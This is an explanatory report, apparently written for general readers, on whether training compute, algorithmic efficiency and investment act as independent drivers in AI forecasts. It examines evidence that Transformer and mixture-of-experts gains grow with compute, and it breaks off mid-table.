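# Interdependence of training compute, algorithmic progress and investment as drivers of AI

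## Compute, algorithms and investment as separate factors in AI forecasts

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually rest on the computing power used to train a model, the efficiency of the training methods, and the money that developers spend. All three have grown roughly exponentially for about a decade, so many well-known forecasts are made by fitting a trend to each, multiplying the trends together, and estimating how capable AI systems will be in a given year. But the same few companies buy the chips, pay the researchers and choose the methods. If the three trends depend on one another, a forecast that treats them as separate could misjudge both the pace of progress and the chance that several measures of it surge in the same year.

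### Training compute and effective compute

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by feeding it text and adjusting the parameters until it predicts the text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train one model. A standard language model needs about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

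In pretraining, traditionally the stage that takes most of the compute, the model learns to predict the next token. Pretraining loss measures its error: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues described the pattern in 2022 with the formula

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

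where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. With the central values that Epoch AI's Direct Approach model (2023) takes from that work, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, doubling the parameters cuts the parameter term by about 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data term by about 18%.

This regularity lets researchers express an improvement in method in terms of compute. Suppose an older method needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a given loss, and a newer method needs 2 × 10²⁴. The newer method's compute-equivalent gain is 3, because the older one needs three times as much compute to match it. If a developer then trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP with the newer method, the model's effective compute is the training compute multiplied by the gain, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is how much compute the older method would have needed for the same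 result.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The training time needed to match its pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. The term "algorithmic" is a little misleading because the progress also includes better training data. In a February 2026 newsletter post, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, prefers "software progress", partly because he thinks data may account for most of the progress.

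A single number is enough to describe the gain from a method only if the method helps small and large models equally. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) did not show equal gains.

### The accounting

Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, scaled so that A = 1 in some base year. Cunningham and colleagues write the usual assumption as C = C(A × T), meaning that capability, C, depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, T, only through their product. Tripling efficiency therefore raises capability by the same amount as tripling compute.

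Training compute in turn equals spending on the training run, S, multiplied by hardware performance per dollar, H. Because everything multiplies, the logarithms add:

log(effective compute) = log A + log S + log H

The growth rates, measured in logarithms, also add. Tom Davidson used this identity in his 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to nearly all of it.

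Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites Epoch AI figures in which the compute available for a leading training run grew by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithms became 3.0 times more efficient, so effective compute grew about 10.7 times a year (10.8 using the rounded factors). In base-10 logarithms, compute contributes 0.56 and algorithms 0.48, for a total of slightly more than one order of magnitude a year. The factor of 3.6 is itself the product of growth in spending on chips and data centres, FLOP per dollar, and the length of training runs. Run length has to be counted separately when "spending" means the price of the hardware rather than the cost of one run.

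Alexander wanted to explain what had gone wrong with Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast, which centred on the 2050s for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people. Cotra had projected spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress separately. Her forecast, like Davidson's after it, had effective compute growing about 3.6 times a year, which matches the growth of physical compute above only by coincidence. Both forecasts were close on spending and hardware, but they expected algorithmic gains of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between 3.6× and 10.7× annual growth in effective compute. The gap compounds, so that after five years effective compute would have grown by a factor of about 600 at the lower rate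 and 140,000 at the higher one. Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the component she had spent the least time on.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, do the same calculation with different inputs. They multiply 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10× a year. They warn that the uncertainties compound when the factors are multiplied.

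Multiplying growth rates in this way is a form of accounting, and it is valid for describing the past whether or not the factors influence one another. Forecasts become unreliable when they change one factor and hold the rest fixed, or give each factor a separate probability and multiply those, because both steps assume the factors are independent.

### How fast each factor grows

Training compute is the better measured of the two main factors. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Cunningham and colleagues cite 4× to 5× for the longer period since 2010. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs have risen 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49× a year. As a rough check, multiplying these gives compute growth of 5.2× a year, close to the 5×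 estimate, although the hardware figure covers only the years since 2023.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less precise. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) fitted statistical models to 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of roughly 3× a year, a figure that became a standard input to later work, including the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. It is now mostly of historical interest. When researchers added newer data, the interval widened to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

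Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common capability scale before comparing their compute, gives a central estimate of 6×, but its results for three model families range from 1× to 50×. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tracked the smallest amount of compute that sufficed to reach each capability level. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports 16× to 60×. This method measures how quickly followers reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, which may differ from the rate of progress at the frontier.

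Ho's best guess in February 2026 was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This estimate includes post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant or a system that reasons at length. Ho says he might give a different number on a different day. His range is still the most sensible one to use because it accounts for the earlier studies and their known faults, including the difficulty of separating the effects of algorithms and compute when both rose together.

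Combining Ho's guess for algorithmic progress with 5× growth in compute gives effective compute growth of 50× a year, nearly five times faster than in Alexander's example. If compute growth stays at 5× and algorithmic progress varies across Ho's interval, effective compute growth ranges from 10× to 250× a year. Varying compute growth between 4× and 6× changes the result far less. Most of the uncertainty in a forecast built on A × T therefore comes from A, the algorithmic factor, which nobody observes directly.

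### Forecasts that project each factor alone

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model is a clear example of separate treatment. Its target is transformative AI, which Epoch AI defines as AI whose wide deployment would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The model compares the effective compute available in each year with the amount that such a system would need, and three projections determine the available amount:

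- Spending on the largest training run grows from a 2023 starting point of $61 million and levels off as it nears a maximum share of world output.
- FLOP per dollar follows the trend in graphics chips, with an extra gain from designing hardware for particular workloads.
- Algorithmic efficiency starts from the historical rate in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude or about 2.5× a year. An adjustment allows for the move to other kinds of AI, and growth slows near an assumed limit.

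A computer then simulates many possible futures. For each one, it draws the uncertain growth rates and limits from their own probability distributions, multiplies algorithms, investment and hardware, and finds the first year in which the product exceeds the requirement. The forecast probability for a given date is the share of futures in which this happens by then. With the default settings, the probability was 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050.

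The procedure makes each draw independently, so a simulated future in which spending stalls has, on average, as much algorithmic progress as one in which spending booms. Epoch AI acknowledged this, describing the model as extrapolative and contrasting it with models that represent the economic processes behind the trends.

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, research spending drives both software and hardware progress, and AI that automates part of the research speeds up both. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models investment in more detail. A hypothetical planner chooses how much of the economy's output to spend on chips, hardware and software research, and everything else. AI then automates tasks, which raises output, and part of the increase is reinvested in AI. GATE still represents algorithmic progress as a single number, which Epoch AI acknowledges as a limitation.

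Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, keep the A × T form but let A grow only through experiments that use compute. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of algorithms. This makes a large difference even with Alexander's modest figures. If the growth of compute halves on a logarithmic scale, from 3.6× to 1.9× a year, and algorithms still improve 3.0× a year, effective compute grows 5.7× a year, or nearly 6,000-fold in five years. If algorithms slow down in proportion, effective compute grows 3.3× a year, or less than 400-fold in five years. The result depends on the strong assumption that compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of better methods.

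Cunningham and colleagues connect the factors in a network of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a one percent change in an input. In one loop of the network, greater capability brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute and data.

### Jumps and joint jumps

These models mostly produce smooth curves. Whether several measures of progress might jump at the same time is a separate question, and answering it requires defining what counts as a jump.

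A jump is a rise in a series far above what its trend and usual noise predict for that period. For a series that grows exponentially, one can test for a jump by taking the logarithm, subtracting the growth that the trend predicts for the period, and comparing the remainder with the usual noise. One possible threshold is two standard deviations, which normally distributed noise would exceed by chance in about one period out of 44. A joint jump is a jump in two or more series within the same period.

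The series may describe either inputs or results. Inputs include the compute of the largest training run, the cost of training, and the capacity of newly sold chips. For results, a study by Epoch AI of whether progress has accelerated used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, alongside a composite of mathematics benchmarks and the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes half the time. Strong new models tend to raise all of these measures at once, so a joint jump in two of them may be one event measured twice. Such a jump is weaker evidence about the drivers of progress than a joint jump in, say, spending and algorithmic efficiency.

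Jumps are also easy to confuse with changes of trend. Epoch AI's index rose 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning, and its leading edge has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The first year at the new pace might count as a jump against the old trend, but later years would not once the trend line reflected the faster pace. The growth in chip sales looks more like a jump. Quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024.

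Suppose a forecaster gives training compute a 10% chance of jumping next year and gives algorithmic efficiency the same chance. Multiplying the two gives a 1% chance that both jump. If they always jumped together because of a shared cause, such as a surge in investment, the correct figure would be 10%. The size of the error in practice depends on how strongly compute, algorithms and investment actually affect one another, and on how much of their apparent connection comes from the way people measure them.

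## Algorithms whose advantage grows with training compute

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and six co-authors trained small language models with old and new methods to test whether better methods help small and large models equally. Most of the improvements they tried brought modest efficiency gains that hardly changed with model size. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was an exception because its advantage over its predecessor grew with compute. They calculated that the advantage of a better way of dividing compute between parameters and data also grew with compute. Such methods are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute. If they account for most past progress, algorithmic efficiency and training compute have not been independent trends.

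### Savings on small models

The experiments were prompted by an estimate from Ho and colleagues. Extending their statistical trend from 2014 to 2023 implied that better pretraining methods had improved models as much as using about 22,000 times more compute would have, but nothing in their data showed a gain that large. They also warned that the extrapolation did not account for scale, even though some old techniques stop helping as models grow and some new ones may do little for small models.

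Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000× by testing one component at a time. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, a model in which each token can draw directly on all the earlier tokens in a passage, which lets training process the whole passage at once. In each test, they replaced a modern component with an older one, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

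The largest single saving, 1.87×, came from applying normalisation before each block of the network instead of after it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady size. A modern optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments, saved 1.67× over an older one. A newer way of encoding word order saved 1.44×, and a newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer, saved 1.17×. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate during training changed the result by less than 5%.

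These savings overlapped, so their combined effect was smaller than the product that independent savings would give. The researchers built a "retro" Transformer with four components reverted to roughly their 2017 forms. The single-component results predicted that the modern version would need 3.55 times less compute, but the measured saving was 1.33×. They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading earlier design, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Multiplying the separate savings predicted 21.7×, but the actual saving was 7.9×. They suggest that parts of a system suit one another, so an old part does worse in a new system than it did in its original one.

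Part of this shortfall depends on which curves are used. The 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Individual training curves give 2.7× for the retro comparison, much closer to the predicted 3.55×, and 5.9× for the LSTM comparison. The overlap among the four Transformer components may therefore be mild, but the LSTM comparison falls well short of 21.7× with either set of curves.

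The researchers then added published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total came to about 76×, and the trend in Ho's data was 290 times larger.

### How the Transformer's lead widens

The researchers next trained LSTMs, retro Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. All the models were trained on the same collection of web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. For each of the three model families, the researchers fitted a curve through the lowest loss reached at each level of compute.

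The modern Transformer's lead over the LSTM was 7.9× at the easier loss of 5.3 and 29× at a harder threshold. The two Transformers, by contrast, improved at nearly the same pace. To see why the lead grows, start from the form of the fitted curves:

L − E = k / C^s

As before, L is the loss and E is its floor (1.9 in these fits). C is training compute, k is a constant and s is the scaling exponent, which determines how fast the avoidable part of the loss falls as compute grows. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

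Suppose that an LSTM trained with compute C_L and a Transformer trained with compute C_T reach the same loss. Write p for the LSTM's exponent and q for the Transformer's. Then

k_L / C_L^p = k_T / C_T^q

and solving for the LSTM's compute gives

C_L = (k_L / k_T)^(1/p) × C_T^(q/p)

The compute-equivalent gain, G, is the ratio C_L / C_T. Dividing both sides by C_T gives the gain as a function of the Transformer's compute:

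G(C_T) = (k_L / k_T)^(1/p) × C_T^(q/p − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last term is C_T to the power of zero, so a single number describes the gain at every scale. If the Transformer's exponent is larger, the gain grows without limit as compute increases. For the modern Transformer, the power is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. For the retro Transformer, the power is about 0.33 and the multiplier is about 2.1.

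One can also write the gain as a function of the LSTM's compute, which changes the power to 1 − p/q, or 0.28 for the modern Transformer. Both versions describe the same pair of curves, but they give very different gains at a given compute, such as 10²² FLOP, because the LSTM needs far more compute than the Transformer to reach the same loss.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The second scale-dependent change concerns how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a much larger share should go to training data, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this.

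The two rules diverge further as compute grows. When compute rises tenfold, Kaplan's rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the dataset only 1.9 times larger. The rule derived from Hoffmann's formula makes the model 2.8 times larger and the dataset 3.5 times larger. Under Kaplan's rule, the shortage of data eventually dominates the loss, and adding parameters does little to reduce it.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models for it. They assumed Hoffmann's formula for loss was correct, calculated the loss that Kaplan's rule would produce at each budget, and found how much compute the better rule would need to match it. Under their formula, the two rules are almost equally efficient at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The gain from rebalancing is 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute level the paper uses for 2023, and about 7× at 10²³. This is in line with the 2× to 4×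 that Ho and colleagues had calculated for the largest models of their time.

Like the Transformer's lead over the LSTM, the gain grows because avoidable loss falls faster with compute under the better method. At large budgets, the loss falls with an exponent of only about 0.076 under Kaplan's rule, against 0.154 under the better rule. This time the gain is plotted against the older method's compute, so it rises as that compute to the power 1 − 0.076/0.154, or about 0.51.

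Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), uses this pattern to explain why the correction took two years. The mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. The calculation also assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's rule. In a later post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach concedes that older models may have been trained much less efficiently than they would have been under that rule. If so, the gain over what developers actually did was larger than 3.7×.

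### The total at 2023 compute

To compare these results with the 22,000× figure, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Because the gains multiply, each gain's fair share of the credit is proportional to its logarithm.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's rule | 3.7× | 16% |
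| Changes with little or no scale dependence | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes together account for a gain of about 1,300× and 88% of the total. The size of the gain depends heavily on which model's compute is fixed. The rounded curves for the LSTM and the retro Transformer give about 1,400×, close to the paper's figure, when the Transformer's compute is set at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but about 230× when the LSTM's compute is set at that level.

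Most of the benefit of better algorithms went to developers who could afford very large training runs. For a small developer training at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the paper estimates that all the algorithmic progress of the period could be worth as little as 20×. That is less than the 32× that hardware would have gained over ten years under Moore's law, with chip performance doubling every two years.

Earlier versions of the paper gave higher totals, which other writers still quote. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version's 21,400×, and notes that the gain would have been only 155× if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The first version extended the curves to 2025 and 2 × 10²³ FLOP. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper, the two main changes made up 91% of the gains at that point. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning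 conference, gives 6,930×. Extending the current curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP would give roughly 10,000×, so the current version's earlier end date explains only part of the fall from 21,400× to 3,360×.

The 352× is also far larger than an earlier estimate of the Transformer's contribution. Ho and colleagues put it at 7.2×, and at 9.6× in the published version of their paper, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 34.5×. The two studies disagree largely because they model the Transformer's advantage differently. In Ho's model, the Transformer could lower the avoidable loss by a fixed percentage, but it had the same scaling exponents as the older designs. If the Transformer's lead widened with compute, the model would attribute the widening to the passage of time, as though researchers had kept finding new methods, rather than to the Transformer.

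Ho's group also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time. These predicted held-out results almost as well as the version they chose, so their data could not show whether the exponents changed. One direct measurement falls between the two estimates. Hernandez and Brown, whom Ho and colleagues cite, found in 2020 that a Transformer matched an older translation system with 61 times less compute.

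### Progress relative to which method?

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older algorithm is used as the reference. Byrnes gives an example in which Transformers are N times more efficient than LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times more efficient at the scale of 2025. Developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. A study that uses LSTMs as its reference will find that algorithms improved tenfold in seven years, or about 39% a year, although nobody improved an algorithm in that time.

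Gundlach and colleagues also show, with their own curves, that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. They consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, identical in design, each trained with more compute than the last. The gain over LSTMs grows 63% a year, but the gain over ordinary dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at 2×, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

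The 63% follows from the gain function. If the gain is proportional to compute raised to some power g, and compute grows 4.1× a year, then

4.1^g = 1.63

so g = ln 1.63 / ln 4.1 = 0.489 / 1.411, or about 0.35. This lies between the powers of 0.33 and 0.39 that the fitted curves give for the retro and modern Transformers when the Transformer's compute is on the axis.

Measured against LSTMs, effective compute is therefore proportional to training compute raised to the power 1.35. When training compute grows 4.1× a year, effective compute grows 6.7×. If compute growth halved on a logarithmic scale, to about 2.0× a year, yearly growth in the efficiency gain over LSTMs would fall from 63% to 28%. If compute stopped growing, the gain would too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model also ties algorithmic progress to compute, but through experiments that lead to new methods. The gain over LSTMs rises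 immediately with training compute and needs no new research. A sudden tenfold rise in compute would therefore raise measured efficiency by a factor of 2.2 in the same year, which affects the chance that compute and efficiency jump together.

This dependence comes partly from the Transformer's real advantage and partly from the choice of reference. A developer still using LSTMs in 2023 would have been further behind than one using them in 2018, and the extra compute of those five years was more useful because developers could train Transformers with it. But the 63% yearly improvement is specific to this comparison, so a forecaster cannot infer from it whether next year's methods will be better than this year's.

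The distinction matters most when a forecast measures compute requirements against one method and algorithmic progress against another. Suppose a forecaster estimates how much compute an advanced AI system would need if built with today's Transformers, but assumes that algorithms will keep improving at a rate measured against LSTMs. If the methods do not change, the forecast will overstate effective compute by a further 63% each year, and after five years it will be too high by a factor of about 11. The forecaster can avoid this error by measuring both quantities against the same method.

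An algorithm whose advantage grows with compute also produces a larger immediate gain if it is discovered later. Forethought points out that a method worth 3× today might be worth 100× if found some years later, when training runs are larger. If the advantage grows as compute to the power of 0.39, that would take roughly an 8,000-fold increase in compute, or a little over six years of growth at 4.1× a year. The later discovery would also be easier to recognise, because even a crude version of the method would beat a carefully tuned rival.

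### The extrapolation and the LSTM baseline

Anson Ho, the lead author of the 22,000× estimate, largely accepts that scale dependence matters. In Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho writes that the experiments support the idea but aren't a "slam-dunk" argument for it. The main objection is that the first version of the paper used training runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to estimate gains at 10²³ FLOP, and scale dependence might itself change over that range.

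The LSTM requires an even longer extrapolation. Ho puts the largest LSTM runs below 10¹⁷ FLOP. A gain of 3,360× for a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means that an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, so the LSTM's curve has to hold over more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the data. Nobody has trained an LSTM near that scale or is likely to.

Over such a distance, a small error in an exponent greatly changes the total. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed at its measured value, and the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Holding the curve's constant fixed instead gave a range of 17× to 2.16 million×, but this test is less informative because it changes the LSTM's loss even where they had measured it. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes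 still accounted for most of the progress. Varying the assumed floor on the loss between 1.6 and 2.2 made much less difference.

The match with earlier work is weak evidence because the total is so sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. In the same calculation, an exponent of 0.062 rather than 0.067 would give a total of about 22,000×, in full agreement with Ho's trend, while 0.080 would give about 100×. The statistical margin on the fitted exponent is only 0.001, but it covers noise in the fit, not the possibility that the LSTMs were badly trained.

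The researchers tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes for every family, using short trial runs, and fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with size. A two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every scale. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, had helped LSTMs in older work, but here it raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. Their Transformer exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found using the same method of splitting text.

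No comparable check exists for the LSTM, because researchers have published very little on how LSTMs scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a wider search over training settings at every model size might find better scaling, and that the field took years to learn how to scale Transformers well. If the settings suited the smallest LSTMs better than the larger ones, the measured exponent would be too low and the extrapolated gain too high.

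The measured slope may also not carry over to LSTMs large enough for the recurrent part of the network to hold most of the parameters. That part distinguishes an LSTM from a Transformer, but it holds only about 6% of the 20.5 million parameters in the largest LSTM. About 19.3 million belong to the vocabulary table, which has 50,257 entries of 384 numbers each. In the largest Transformer, the vocabulary table holds less than half of the parameters.

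Training on short passages could also have made the Transformer's lead look too small. All the models trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers may be better than LSTMs at using long passages, as Ho and colleagues note.

The LSTM's weak slope also does not seem to be a general fault of networks that read one token at a time. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares Transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, using 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, trained with 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. These runs reach the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues could only extrapolate. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than a dense Transformer at every compute budget. Its recurrent step takes less compute than the Transformer's comparison of every token with every earlier one, which leaves more compute for a larger model. An outside replication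 would be valuable, because the team includes Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the original LSTM, and some members work for NXAI, a company with an interest in the design.

The historical comparison still holds, since nobody had the xLSTM in 2012, but the xLSTM affects how to interpret the 352× figure. Some of the Transformer's growing lead may come from features that designers could have added to the LSTM, rather than from attention, the mechanism that relates one token to another.

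### The remaining 6.5×

Even if the 3,360× figure is right, it is a factor of 6.5 below 22,000×. To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues suggest better data, improved tokenisation, errors in the exponents and many small improvements that they did not test.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, offers some evidence of missing improvements. Programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips, and they document every record. In the later post, Gundlach used these records to estimate that algorithms improved about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026 with model size and data held constant. This is close to the rate the first version of the paper implied for models trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it supports the claim that progress is slow when scale is fixed.

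The agreement is weaker over the years that both sources cover. For 2019 to 2023, the paper's experiments predict a gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach thinks the paper probably missed some improvements from this period, which could explain part of the 6.5×. Other speedrun gains may come from tricks that work only on small models. None of the competition's improvements appeared to depend strongly on scale, and gains were slightly larger for the smaller models. Gundlach also acknowledges a selection effect in the original study. The researchers chose historically important methods, which had survived the move to larger models, so their sample would tend to leave out methods whose advantage shrinks with scale.

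The gap also depends on the years covered. Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000× for 2014 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues compare this with their own total of 3,360× for 2012 to 2023. At Ho's pace of one halving every eight months, the two extra years would multiply the estimate by eight, to about 176,000×, and raise the unexplained factor from 6.5 to about 52. However, Ho's 95% interval for the halving time corresponds to anything from about 200× to 3 million× over nine years, and 3,360× is well inside this range. The two studies also measured loss on different texts, so their results could differ somewhat even if both are right.

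Byrnes had found the first version's almost perfect match with Ho's trend suspicious because the paper left out several kinds of improvement that should have accounted for some of the progress, such as methods that let models handle long documents. The current version's total is lower, so the omitted improvements could account for some of the remaining progress.

Scale dependence has not yet been independently tested with larger models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not examine it because its suitable starting models did not span several orders of magnitude of compute. The most direct test would be to train well-tuned LSTMs at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a leading model today. If the fitted curves hold, a modern Transformer trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP should match an LSTM trained with about 10²⁰ FLOP.

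## Whether sparse models, reinforcement learning and better data also depend on scale

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is the best-documented case of an advantage that grows with compute, but the field completed it years ago. A forecast of the next few years depends more on mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and better training data, which developers are still improving. If the gains from these methods also grow with compute, a surge in compute will raise measured efficiency at the same time.

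### An early attempt to sort the methods

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides well-known innovations into compute-independent methods, which help about as much with a little compute as with a lot, and compute-dependent methods, which help little, or even do harm, until compute is large.

The team used published results to estimate gains of 20× to 50× for the Transformer, 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts models, and 4.8× to 7× for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. They classed all three as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods had smaller gains, such as 1.67× for layer normalisation and 1.7× for rotary encoding of word order. In the newsletter post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, team member Josephson (2025) puts the compute-dependent share of the total historical gain at perhaps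 99%. On a logarithmic scale, the share is 86% to 89%, based on the team's estimates.

Most of these estimates compare published models at a single scale, so they measure the size of a gain but not whether it grew with scale. Some also combine the effects of several causes. The 11× estimate for mixture-of-experts, for example, is the ratio of the chip-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which were trained on different chips and differed in many methods besides mixture-of-experts.

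The team also ran experiments, training language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They measured how many steps each method needed to reach the baseline model's final loss. Two compute-dependent methods did much worse than the baseline in the smaller model and about as well in the larger one. The gain from sparse attention, where 1× matches the baseline, rose from 0.52× to 0.96×, and that from multi-query attention rose from 0.67× to 0.93×. The team took this as support for the classification.

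The other results fit less well. The gain from layer normalisation fell from 1.84× to 1.42× in the larger model, and the combined gain from three supposedly compute-independent methods fell from 3.48× to 1.80×. The reported gain of 0.96× for sparse attention in the larger model also contradicts the team's definition of a gain. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, below the baseline's 3.54, so it must have matched the baseline within the 50,000 steps, and its gain should be at least 1×.

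The test of multi-query attention has a more basic problem, because Sanderson and colleagues measured training loss, which the method was never meant to improve. Attention normally runs as several parallel "heads", each with its own stored record of the earlier tokens. Multi-query attention makes the heads share one record, which saves memory when the model generates text. In the original 2019 tests, it cut generation time from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token with almost no loss of quality. Sanderson and colleagues' result does not show whether these reductions in memory use and generation time depend on scale.

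They suggest that compute-dependent methods all change the attention mechanism. Mixture-of-experts is a counterexample, since it usually replaces a different part of the network. They did not test it, although it is the most important of the newer methods on their list.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In each layer of a standard Transformer, a feed-forward network follows the attention step and processes each token separately. Mixture-of-experts models, which researchers describe as sparse, replace this network with many parallel networks, called experts, and use a small router to pick a few experts for each token. Adding experts gives the model more parameters but hardly increases the computation per token, because each token still uses only a few experts.

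Two scaling studies disagree with the flat 2× gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* took from earlier literature.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. For a design that uses 3.1% of its experts for each token, they predict a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP. In their formula, the gain is a power of the share of experts in use, after a small adjustment that turns 3.1% into about 0.047. The exponent falls by 0.076 for every tenfold increase in compute, so each tenfold increase multiplies the gain by

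0.047^(−0.076) ≈ 1.26

This is the same as a gain proportional to compute to the power of 0.10.

The experiments behind the formula used at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. To test the prediction at a larger scale, the team trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a sparse model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The sparse model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for a gain of about 7× at that scale, but a single pair of models cannot show that the gain grows with scale.

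*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) found much larger gains of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40× beyond 10²⁵. A doubling over that range means the gain grows by about 15% with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Source | Gain over a dense Transformer | Growth per tenfold increase in compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2× at all scales | None | Earlier literature |
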